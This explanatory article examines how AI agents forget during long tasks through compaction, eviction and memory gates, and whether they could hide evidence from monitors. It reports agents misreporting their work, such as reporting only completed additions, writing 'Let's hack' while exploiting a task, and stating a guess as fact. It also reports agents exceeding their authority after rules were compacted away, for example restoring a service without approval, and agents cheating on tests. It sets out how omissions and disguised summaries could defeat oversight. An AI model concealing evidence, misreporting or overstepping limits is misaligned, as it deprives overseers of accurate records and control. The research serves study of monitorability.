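# Selective forgetting inside a task and whether AI agents can learn to hide information from monitors

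## What does it mean for an agent to forget during a task, and what can an overseer read?

An AI agent is a language model, or another trained program, that works through a task by taking actions and reading their results. On a long task, an agent gathers more text than it can use, so it has to drop some. Selective forgetting means choosing, during the task, what to keep and what to drop. The people responsible for an agent often check what it did by reading the same text. An agent that controls what stays in that text might therefore learn, by design or as a side effect of training, to drop or disguise the evidence they would look for.

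### How an agent works and why it runs out of room

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". At each turn, the model reads the text it has been given, writes some reasoning and calls a tool. The surrounding software adds the tool's result to the text, and the next turn starts.

Suppose an accounts agent has 40 supplier invoices to pay. It opens each invoice, checks that a manager has approved the payment, and sends the money. The approval field on invoice 17 is empty, but the agent pays it anyway, even though company rules require approval. Later it writes a summary of its work.

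In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write one turn of such a loop as aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q). The agent's policy π produces the action a at step t from the current observation o (including any history the agent can still see), a signal m retrieved from memory, and the task Q. The empty field at invoice 17 can affect what the agent does at invoice 30 only if some trace of it remains in o or m. The *working context* is the text and stored state that the agent can still draw on at a given step. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which store keys and values for each past token, or piece of a word, so that later tokens can attend to it. These keys and values, called the KV cache, are part of the stored state.

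A model's context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million, both for flagship models of September 2026. Long tasks exceed these limits. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one software engineering benchmark.

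An agent's accuracy falls as its context grows, well before the window is full and even when everything the task needs is still there. The underlying transformer relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. Engineers call this loss of accuracy context rot, and Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, cite losses of 14 to 85 per cent. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that if nobody intervenes, the session either ends when the window fills or starts losing its oldest content without warning.

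The usual remedy is *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which the model itself writes the summary that replaces the older turns. Other systems use *eviction*, which permanently removes entries from the working context or the KV cache, often by a simple rule such as age. Some developers train the agent to choose what to keep, and any such learned rule is a *memory gate*.

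Compacting an agent's context requires guessing what will matter later. Chen and colleagues studied coding and web-browsing agents that failed after compaction and attributed roughly 90 per cent of the failures to omissions. In one browsing run, the agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified the correct one. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to the correct one. The agents had nothing to hide in these tasks, so innocent loss is common and a gap in a summary is weak evidence of deliberate hiding.

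Omissions also carry over from one summary to the next. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after each compaction, the summary is the agent's only record of the steps it replaced, and the next summary is built from it. Once the accounts agent has reduced its first 25 payments to "invoices 1–25 paid", no later summary can include the missing approval unless the agent opens the invoice again.

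Two older terms sound similar but concern a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition, under which the altered model should be (approximately) indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when further training overwrites them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that unlearning methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to cause catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting during a task doesn't change the weights, so the accounts agent handles approvals as well after compaction as before it.

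### The working context and the full log

The *full log* is a complete record of what the agent read, wrote and did, kept outside the agent's reach. Dropping an item from the working context doesn't change the full log. *Compaction*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), documents how this works in Inspect, the institute's software framework for running tests on AI systems. Compaction changes only the input that the model sees, and Inspect retains the whole message history. One compaction method clears the model's older reasoning first, then older tool results. By default, it keeps the reasoning from the latest turn and the three most recent tool results. Under those settings, the accounts agent could reach invoice 30 with no access to the empty approval field or to its own reasoning about it, while an auditor with the history could read both.

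All this assumes that somebody keeps the log. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation that, after compaction, they can leave earlier items out of later requests to the model. It encrypts the item that carries the agent's state forward and describes it as "not intended to be human-interpretable". A company that stored only what the next request needed would have a summary it could not read and no original to compare it with.

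### What a monitor can read

A *monitor* is a person, model or program that inspects an agent's record, reasoning or internal state for misconduct. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is easier to measure when defined more narrowly, as how well a monitor can predict a particular property of the agent's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. For the accounts agent, the property might be "paid an invoice without approval", and how well a monitor can predict it depends heavily on which material the monitor gets.

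Actions are the firmest evidence, since the money for invoice 17 did leave the account. But the transfer looks like the other 39 unless the monitor also sees the empty field. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors with different access, and those that saw only actions did much worse than those that read the reasoning or all messages. In several examples from a small model, the reasoning openly made a link to a cue in the prompt, but the final answer right after it left that link out.

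That reasoning is the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before it acts or answers. A monitor may also read the agent's memory notes and summaries. These are short and quick to review, but the agent has already decided what goes into them.

The remaining source is the *hidden state*, the numbers inside a network that carry information from one step to the next. Researchers read it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to pick out one fact. For *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of misleading reports by agents, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed transcripts through a separate open-weight model and trained probes on that model's hidden states. The probe for false claims caught 57 per cent of the runs that contained one, with the alarm threshold set to wrongly flag 2 per cent of neutral turns. The result has little bearing on omissions, because 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in the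 test involved false claims.

### Why written reasoning became useful for oversight

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, makes the general case for reading an agent's reasoning, based partly on how transformers work. While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and the fixed number of layers limits how many reasoning steps it can take in sequence before producing a token. To continue, it must write the token and read it back in at the first layer. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore passes through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually follow that text because the model learned to write from human language.

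The chain of thought can also contain things that training would have removed from an answer, because developers reward reasoning models mainly for their final answers and, in the standard set-up, do not directly reward or penalise the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning when they exploited a flaw in a task. OpenAI already monitors chains of thought, and its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

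Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from the *propensity* to do so. A model may be unable to carry out a sabotage plan with many dependent steps without writing out its reasoning, which gives a monitor something to find. But noticing the empty field on invoice 17 and paying anyway takes almost no serial reasoning, so a monitor would depend on the agent's habit of mentioning such things. Korbak and colleagues say this habit is less reliable than necessity, and that even on hard tasks the incriminating part of the reasoning may never appear in the text.

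Later experiments support their last point. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult diagnosis problems and kept the cases in which a model had less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the answer without written reasoning. They then compared how often it reached the answer with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers and one clinical attribute at least 24 per cent, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Their explanation is that a model may need to write to solve one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory units, while another fact affects the answer in a single unwritten step. An empty approval field could affect a decision to pay in the same way.

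The position paper called the opportunity fragile, and later evidence supports that view. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures, how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a follow-up to the institute's May report on loss of oversight, found that several of the properties that help monitoring were weakening in pre-release tests.

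### Four explanations for one missing line

Suppose the accounts agent's summary reads "All 40 invoices paid, no failed transfers". A monitor with the full log can see that invoice 17 had no approval and that the summary omits this, but it is harder to establish why.

It may be *ordinary forgetting*. In that case, the working context filled up around invoice 25, and compaction shortened the early payments to a single line that left out the approval check. The agent then had no record of the check when it wrote the summary.

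In a *careless omission*, the empty field is still in the working context, but the agent's summary covers totals and failed transfers and does not mention approvals for any invoice. The agent would write the same summary for a reader who had no power to act on it.

*Concealment by dropping* can produce the same sentence. The agent leaves out that the approval is missing, or discards that fact at an earlier compaction, because a monitor would act on it. In otherwise identical runs with no monitor, the summary includes "invoice 17 paid, approval missing".

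In *concealment by disguise*, the agent does mention invoice 17, but in a form that a monitor would pass over, such as "invoice 17 settled under the usual arrangement" when no arrangement exists. A disguised entry may also keep the fact available to the agent, for instance to help it avoid drawing attention to that supplier later.

*Concealment* is leaving out or disguising information because a monitor would otherwise act on it. This definition concerns behaviour and doesn't assume intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly defines deception by the false beliefs a system's signals produce and the resulting benefit to the system, whatever its mental states. To measure the "because", let p₁ be the rate at which the agent omits the missing approval when it has reason to expect a monitor, and p₀ the rate when it has none. If the agent omits it in 60 of 100 monitored runs and 15 of 100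 unmonitored ones, the fraction (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ is 0.75, so at least three quarters of the omissions in the monitored runs depend on the monitoring. Bürger and colleagues use the same fraction, which epidemiologists call the excess fraction, to estimate how often a patient's attribute influenced a diagnosis. They stress that it describes a set of cases and can't establish the cause in any single one.

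An agent that expects an auditor might write shorter summaries, so a comparison of monitored and unmonitored runs needs harmless details of the same kind as a control. An agent penalised during training for visible violations might also have learned to omit them whether or not it is monitored. The two kinds of run would then show no difference, and the dependence on monitoring would appear only in a comparison with an agent that never faced the penalty.

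Zhang and colleagues define concealment more widely in their benchmark. An agent conceals when its report omits a material fact it already knew, and the report either implies completeness or should have disclosed that fact. Across nine models, 69 of the 414 deceptive runs they could classify by type were concealment. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove songs in a playlist. It abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. The paired runs vary the pressure on the agent but not whether a monitor is present, so the label can also cover careless omissions.

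"Already knew" is also ambiguous for an agent that forgets. If the accounts agent discards the empty field during compaction at invoice 25 and writes its report at invoice 40, the report is faithful to everything the agent still remembers. Any concealment happened 15 invoices earlier, in a memory operation that a check of the final report would not cover.

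## How do agents learn what to keep and what to drop?

An agent may discard an empty approval field at invoice 25 because a programmer wrote a rule such as "clear the oldest tool results first". It may instead be following a rule it learned, in which case what it drops depends on what its training rewarded.

Neural networks have had a form of learned forgetting since about 2000, when researchers added a forget gate to the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of stored numbers, c, from each step to the next. It updates each number as follows:

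cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

The first term is the old value, cₜ₋₁, multiplied by the forget gate fₜ, which lies between 0 (erase) and 1 (keep). The second is a new candidate value, gₜ, multiplied by the input gate iₜ, which sets how much of it to store. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 and nothing new comes in, about 35 per cent of a stored value remains after ten steps. The network computes both gates from its current input and its previous output, so what it forgets can vary with the input. Because the gates vary smoothly, ordinary training can calculate how a slightly higher or lower fₜ would have changed the final error, and adjust the network accordingly.

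A transformer that evicts past tokens either keeps or drops each one, and gradients can't be computed directly through these all-or-nothing choices. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the model sample its choices at random, then making the choices that came before a high reward more likely.

### Forgetting inside the KV cache

Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Garbage Collection*, trained a language model in this way to manage its own KV cache. The model takes two kinds of action. It writes tokens, as any language model does, and at regular intervals it chooses which cache entries to evict. The training problem is to

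maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ B

where R is the task reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), C is the memory used, B is the budget, and E denotes an average over runs. The model can't buy more memory with better answers, because the software enforces the budget by evicting a fixed fraction of the entries every time.

Between evictions, each layer of the transformer adds one cache entry per token. After every d new tokens, the model pauses and permanently evicts a fraction e of the entries. Let L be the number of entries in one layer just before an eviction. The eviction leaves (1 − e)L of them, and d more arrive before the next one. Once the cache has settled, it has the same size before each eviction:

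L = (1 − e)L + d, so eL = d and L = d/e.

With d = 512 and e = 0.5, L is 1,024. If the first eviction comes at 512 entries, the later peaks are 768, 896, 960 and 992, each closing half of the remaining distance to 1,024. The limit doesn't depend on how long the model reasons, but staying under it puts old entries through repeated evictions. If evictions were random, an entry would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten of them, so any entry left from the start of a long run almost certainly survived because of its scores.

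The scores come from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it computes a new one. At each eviction, the method measures how strongly the five most recent tokens attend to every earlier entry in the layer. It averages the results over blocks of 32 neighbouring tokens and evicts whole blocks, because a final answer gives very little information about whether dropping one particular token helped. The method needs no new parameters. An accounts agent built this way and working on invoice 30 would score the approval field of invoice 17 by how strongly its last five tokens attended to it.

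During training, the model adds random noise to the blocks' scores before keeping the highest scorers, so it sometimes keeps a block it would otherwise have dropped. Because this is Gumbel noise, the result is equivalent to drawing blocks one at a time, where a block with score s has a chance of exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the blocks not yet drawn. This makes it easy to calculate the probability of any particular set of evictions, which reinforcement learning requires. After training, the model keeps the top scorers without adding noise.

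The same reward trains both the reasoning and the forgetting. In their main experiment, Li, Hamid and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times, and scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token and every eviction in the successful attempts and lowers it in the failed ones. An eviction in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely whether or not it helped. The eviction scores use the same attention weights as the reasoning, so training one also changes the other.

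The main experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the puzzles before training. After training, it solved 49.6 per cent of 1,024 new puzzles, with a peak cache 2.4 times smaller than it would have needed without eviction. The next-best method reached 21.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other four methods were fixed rules applied to a model that had trained only with a full cache.

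A fairer test is a version of the same system that was trained with evictions but received no learning signal for choosing what to evict. It reached 35.7 per cent, so learning what to forget added about 14 points. Accuracy fell to 2.5 per cent in another version, where training calculated each token's probability as if nothing had been evicted. On competition mathematics, the full method came fairly close to a model with no eviction when it cut the peak cache by a factor of two to three. The fixed rules were inconsistent. One that also relied on attention failed badly on Countdown but did reasonably well on mathematics.

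The model can evict tokens of the prompt, including its instructions, as readily as tokens it wrote itself, which matters for oversight. In Countdown, the reward gives the prompt some protection, because a model that lost track of the target number would tend to fail. The reward wouldn't protect an instruction that the model could ignore without lowering its score, such as "Pay nothing without approval" if the score counted only invoices paid. The experiments covered only puzzles and mathematics, so they don't show whether a model would keep such an instruction.

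Second, every layer evicts the same fraction of entries but chooses them separately. The approval rule might be missing from the fourth layer and intact in the twentieth, in which case there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the model has forgotten it. The transcript doesn't show what was evicted either, because the prompt and reasoning remain complete there even after the model loses access to parts of them. A developer could help a monitor by saving which entries survived each eviction, as Li, Hamid and colleagues already do during training with negligible overhead. But the monitor would get a separate list of token positions for every layer rather than a single readable list of what the model forgot.

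### Memory gates that act on text

Memory gates can also work on text, which makes their choices much easier to inspect. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave a research agent a tool for editing its own history. The agent lists the identifiers of the past steps to delete and writes a note to replace them, and the software removes those steps from the working context. A monitor with the full log can see exactly which steps the agent deleted and compare them with the note.

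Without training, strong models used this tool badly. Some ignored it, and others called it repeatedly. The team therefore first trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on 930 successful examples from a stronger model that had received reminders to tidy its context, then used reinforcement learning. On questions with two to eight parts, the trained agent answered 59.1 per cent of the parts correctly, with an average of 3,500 tokens in its context. An agent of the same size with the same training but no memory tool scored 51.4 per cent, and a 235-billion-parameter model that kept everything scored 53.1 per cent. Learning *when* to prune contributed little, since a version that had to prune every five turns still scored 58.2 per cent.

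The trained agent developed its own habit of deleting about two steps at a time while researching and about six when it had finished a part of the question, so most of its working disappeared just as it wrote down its conclusion. In one failed run, it searched for an American actress born in 1956 who had recorded a certain song, and found nobody who fitted. It deleted seven steps and wrote a note concluding that Toni Braxton "must be the intended answer", though none of its searches supported this. It then stated the guess as fact in its final answer. Zhang, Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot recover details once it has summarised them.

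*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to rewrite one compact internal state at every turn, so the agent does not choose when to forget. This state serves as both its memory and its reasoning, which keeps its context nearly constant in size. On tasks with 16 questions each, a 7-billion-parameter agent performed 3.5 times as well as an untrained model twice its size and used 3.7 times less memory. When Zhang, Shu and colleagues retrained this design on their own data, it scored 43.5 per cent on their multi-part questions, well below their own agent. Rewriting the state at every turn may reduce accuracy, although a competitor's reimplementation is weak evidence for that.

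A third design keeps notes outside the working context, in a memory bank that lasts from one conversation to the next. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to manage such a bank with four operations: add an entry, update one, delete one, or do nothing. In one example, a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. A model without this training treated the second remark as a contradiction, so it deleted the entry about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained model updated the entry to say that the user had two dogs.

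After each memory operation, a second, fixed model uses the memory bank to answer a question, and the manager earns a reward if the answer exactly matches the correct one. Training on just 152 questions was enough to beat the strongest earlier system on a benchmark of long conversations, where another model acting as judge accepted 62.7 per cent of the answers, against 45.7 per cent for the earlier system. Training the manager to imitate a stronger model's memory operations worked almost as well, scoring 58.8 per cent on the same base model and nearly tying on another. In this design, the training questions determine what is worth remembering. If none of them concerns approvals, the manager can delete every approval record without losing any reward.

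In all of these systems, the agent loses any item that leaves its memory unless it can find the information again. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes VISTA, a system that lets the agent choose between archiving and deleting. VISTA divides the working context into numbered blocks and shows the agent a dashboard with each block's size and age and the room left. If the agent archives a block, VISTA replaces it with a short summary and the path to a file where the agent can later read the exact text. If the agent deletes a block, it can't get the text back. The software logs the raw transcript in either case, so the choice affects only what the agent itself can recover.

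VISTA works without any training. With Gemini-3-Flash, it solved 50.7 per cent of the tasks in LOCA-Bench, a benchmark of very long tasks, compared with 22.7 per cent for an ordinary agent. Its score fell to 45.3 per cent when it could not read archived text back, and to 37.3 per cent when only the dashboard was removed. Reading archived text back mattered more on a web research benchmark, where removing that ability cut the score from 58.0 to 43.3 per cent.

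Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can do without recovery. Suppose a history contains N unrelated blocks of k bits each, the agent can keep only B bits, and someone then asks for one block at random. The chance that the agent can reproduce the block exactly is at most

B/(Nk) + 1/k.

For 40 invoice records of 1,000 bits each and a summary of 4,000 bits, this comes to 0.1 + 0.001, or about 10 per cent. Real records are more repetitive than the random blocks in the proof and compress better, so the true figure would be higher. But an auditor's question about invoice 17 has the same form, because it comes after the agent has chosen what to keep. An agent that had archived all 40 records could look up the answer.

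### Summaries written under training

Developers can also train an agent to write the summaries it produces at compaction. By 2025 researchers were training this together with the rest of the agent's behaviour, and several groups developed the method further in 2026. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the summary matters by changing only the model that wrote a coding agent's summaries. Depending on the model, the agent solved between 49.0 and 55.5 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

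Li, Hou and colleagues train an agent that writes a summary when its context is nearly full, then continues with the system prompt, the summary and its last two turns. The only reward is the final result of the task, and it trains the summary as well as the code. They decided against a separate reward for good summaries because a hand-made measure of quality might miss details the agent needs to continue.

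The method raised a 106-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8 to 66.4 per cent on 200 of the SWE-bench tasks. A version that trained with compaction but didn't train the summaries reached 64.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from practice at working from summaries. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, nearly all the gain came from training the summaries. The method has also been used outside laboratory experiments, to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

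Trained summaries grew longer and more detailed as training went on, whereas untrained ones shrank. This is the most encouraging result for an overseer, because it shows that rewarding an agent for finishing the task can favour a fuller record, at least of details that help with the work, such as file paths and error messages.

*AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to compact its context, as well as what the summary should contain and how to continue afterwards. The agent learns these decisions from whether its finished code passes the task's tests.

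A single pass or fail at the end says little about which of several summaries was at fault. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. After a compaction, they compare the probabilities the model gives to each next token with those it would have given if it still had the full history. The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Training then maximises

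J = J(task) − λD

where D is the total gap over the actions that follow the summary and λ sets how much it counts. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 58.2 to 62.8 per cent on web research and from 46.8 to 51.1 per cent on coding, compared with training on the task reward alone. Scoring the summaries was not enough by itself, and it slightly lowered the research result. The gains came from also training the agent's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history.

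*SuffiCE* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea over a shorter stretch. The agent writes its summary but keeps the full history for up to three more actions. The summary's score is the log-probability of those actions given the summary, minus their log-probability given the full history. A summary that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged scores zero on average, and one that loses something the agent needed scores below zero. An agent could get a perfect score by copying its whole history, so the method adds a length penalty that starts at 512 tokens and reaches its maximum at 1,024. On a set of simulated household tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time, against 81.0 per cent with the outcome reward alone.

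These two methods come closest to rewarding an agent for keeping information, but they protect only information that affects the agent's own behaviour. The missing approval on invoice 17 doesn't affect how the accounts agent pays the next three invoices. Under *SuffiCE*, a summary could leave out the missing approval without being penalised, and the length penalty would favour leaving it out.

*RECAP* compares behaviour until the next compaction or the end of the task, which may include the final report. A summary that doesn't mention the missing approval scores worse if the agent would have reported it with its full history in view, because the omission changes the report. The omission does not lower the score if the agent would have left the approval out of the report anyway. The method therefore preserves evidence to the extent that the agent would already have acted on it.

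Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, reward the notes themselves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about whole books with at most 20,000 tokens in view, so it lost anything it hadn't written down before a compaction. Larger models rarely used the note tool properly, and GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on a 337-question test. The team first fine-tuned their model on examples with notes about key findings, mistakes to avoid and next steps, then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for valid notes. Accuracy rose from 36.9 per cent for the original model to 67.8 per cent for the finished system.

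"Valid" here refers to the notes' form. The agent must write at least one note before each compaction and fewer than five in total, do some work between notes, and avoid repeating itself too closely. A note that omits something important can earn the bonus just as easily as a complete one.

### What the rewards leave out

Nine of these training schemes have a published reward that can be checked for a term that would favour keeping evidence:

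| Work | What raises the reward | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Garbage Collection* | Correct answer | In the mathematics training, finishing before the first eviction |
| *Memory as Action* | Correct answer | Exceeding 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps |
| *Memory-R1* | Exact match with the correct answer | No separate penalty |
| VISTA, in its optional trained version | Task score | A crowded context, invalid memory operations, archiving a block and restoring it at once |
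| *CompactionRL* | Task success | No separate penalty |
| *AutoCompact* | Passing the task's tests | No separate penalty |
| *RECAP* | Task success | Behaviour that departs from full-history behaviour |
| *SuffiCE* | Task success | Summaries that make the agent's next actions less likely, long summaries |
| *MEMENTO* | Correct answer, correct format, valid notes, well-judged confidence | No separate penalty |

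None of the nine has a reward term for keeping information that someone other than the agent might need. Two of them slightly encourage discarding information. In the mathematics training for *Neural Garbage Collection*, a correct answer scored zero if the model reached it before it had to evict anything, because such a run taught it nothing about eviction. In the trained version of VISTA, an archived block's summary and file path still count towards how full the context is. Deleting the block frees that space too, so the reward slightly favours deleting it when space is short and the task no longer needs it.

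This is far from teaching an agent to hide things. The rewards don't treat evidence of violations differently from other information, so the agent will tend to keep evidence that helps with the task. All of these systems deliberately limit space, so the agent may drop evidence that doesn't help in favor of details that do. To actively push an agent to conceal evidence, training would need something more, such as a penalty whenever a monitor finds a violation.

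It would not be hard to add a term for the overseer to the reward. *Memory-R1* already scores memory operations by whether a second model can answer questions from what remains, and some of those questions could come from an auditor. Xue and colleagues come closest to this idea in their ethics statement, which warns that omitting constraints from a summary can cause errors that compound over later turns. They recommend that deployed systems have human oversight and safety constraints that compaction cannot change or remove, but they include neither in the reward.

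## What does an overseer lose when an agent drops or summarises its history?

Suppose the accounts agent starts its task by reading a company policy that includes the rule "Pay nothing without approval". Compaction can remove that rule, and the agent may then pay invoice 17 because it no longer knows to wait. Compaction can also keep the rule but remove the fact that invoice 17 had no approval. An auditor who reads only the summary then has no reason to question the payment. Researchers have measured both the loss of rules and the loss of evidence in agents that had nothing to hide.

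### How often compaction removes rules

Heavy compression loses information even when the subject is harmless. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers compressed 2,000 facts about drugs in a Claude model's context to about a thirty-seventh of their original length. The model then correctly answered questions about 8 of 20 randomly chosen facts and responded that the other 12 were gone.

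Summaries of working sessions lose some kinds of instruction far more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines transcripts of real coding sessions, in which compaction lost 6.2 per cent of the requirements for what the software should do, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how the agent should work and 36.8 per cent of those about what it should leave alone. An agent that forgets a required feature can often work it out again from the half-finished code, but the code doesn't show which folders the user told it not to touch. The accounts agent has the same problem, because a list of completed payments doesn't show that each one needed approval.

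*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) measures how many safety rules survive repeated compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compressed 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for AI agents, using the compaction command from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The model was prompted to halve the length and keep every safety rule word for word. After one round, 53 per cent of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10 per cent did. That is equivalent to losing about a third of the remaining rules in each round after the first. Three other models kept 45 to 52 per cent after one round.

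The exact level is uncertain. The researchers cut overlong summaries to the length limit before scoring them, which may have removed some rules that the model had kept. They also give a lower range for one round, 19 to 42 per cent, in the study's limitations. But their automatic scoring was lenient. Human reviewers found that 28 per cent of the rules it counted as preserved had become weaker, usually because a qualifier was missing.

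The summaries dropped rules more often than other instructions in this test too. The Sonnet summaries that kept 53 per cent of the safety rules kept 83 per cent of the step-by-step procedures. Rules are harder to keep partly because they can look like ordinary facts. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids a prescription without using a word such as "never". When Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules as plain statements, GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62 per cent of them as rules, compared with all of them in the three other phrasings. About half the sentences they sampled from the safety sections of US drug labels were plain statements.

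Their remedy is to label each line by type before compaction and copy the rules unchanged, which preserved 96 per cent of the rules over five rounds. But this loses more of the background facts and preferences, only about half of which survived a single round. It also does not protect rules that the classifier fails to recognise.

Losing a rule doesn't always change a decision. In 200 medical scenarios, ordinary Sonnet summaries preserved the relevant safety text 81 per cent of the time. The agent still made the right decision in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 96.5 per cent when it had the full policy. A likely reason is that the model already knew many of the dangers from its training, though it could not know a particular company's rules that way.

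### What agents do once a rule is gone

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break rules that have been lost from their history. In each session, the agent received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless tasks, and then received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Nine rules, seven models and three repetitions gave 189 runs per condition, or 1,323 across all seven conditions. A program checked the agent's final action, for example whether an email went to an address outside the company.

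No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the agents broke it in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent when they had never received it. The rate after compaction ranged from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

The violation rate v depends on how often the summary drops the rule and on what the agent does in each case:

v = d × v(dropped) + (1 − d) × v(kept)

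where d is the share of summaries that drop the rule. Three judge models re-scored 81 of the compaction runs and decided by majority vote whether the rule had survived. It had disappeared in 63 runs, and the agent broke it in 40 per cent of those. It had survived in 18, and the agent never broke it. The formula then gives 0.78 × 0.40 + 0.22 × 0, or about 31 per cent, almost all of it due to lost rules.

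A longer text could also distract an agent from a rule that is still there. Chen tested this possibility with GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when given a summary that left the rule out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. With GLM's summaries, all three agents tested broke it in 7 to 13 per cent of runs. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the differences are large. A company could therefore test an agent, find that it obeys every rule, and get quite different behaviour after changing the model that summarises its history.

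Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation. For five such rules, violations rose by 50 percentage points on average. Violations of one of them, a $100 limit on purchases similar to the accounts agent's approval rule, rose by 43 points. For four rules that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, the average rise was only 6 points. A safety test that covers only widely shared rules would miss most of the increase in violations.

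Chen's headline figure is high because the summaries were very short. As the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23 to 88 per cent and violations fell from 28 to 7 per cent. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from a user's standing instruction and by 45 when it came from a memory entry.

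In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed the rules from an agent's history rather than relying on a summariser to drop them. They gave five models simulated workplace tasks in which an agent could finish the job properly but could also exceed its authority. For four of the tasks, they compared three versions of the agent's history, with 100 runs of each. The agents committed no violations with the full history or with a compacted history that kept the rules, but they committed violations in 87 per cent of runs with a compacted history that left the rules out.

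In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to restore an earlier version of a faulty service, then wait for the release owner's approval. The shortened history kept the goal and the fact that an earlier version was available, but omitted the need for approval. The agent restored the earlier version without approval in all 25 runs.

The experimenters removed the rules every time, so the 87 per cent figure describes what happens after a rule has gone. It is also high because they chose four tasks that produced many violations. Across all ten tasks, the rate was 62 per cent of 250 runs, and it fell to zero when Ying and colleagues restored the rules. In a separate experiment with six other tasks, agents without the rules committed violations in 55 per cent of runs when the software offered a forbidden action, and in none when it didn't. Agents with the rules in view still committed violations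 in 9 per cent of runs when a forbidden action was available, so keeping the text of a rule isn't always enough to prevent violations.

Bad behaviour after compaction can also have causes other than lost rules. In one set of programming tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. But the agents had begun to cheat before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in their context.

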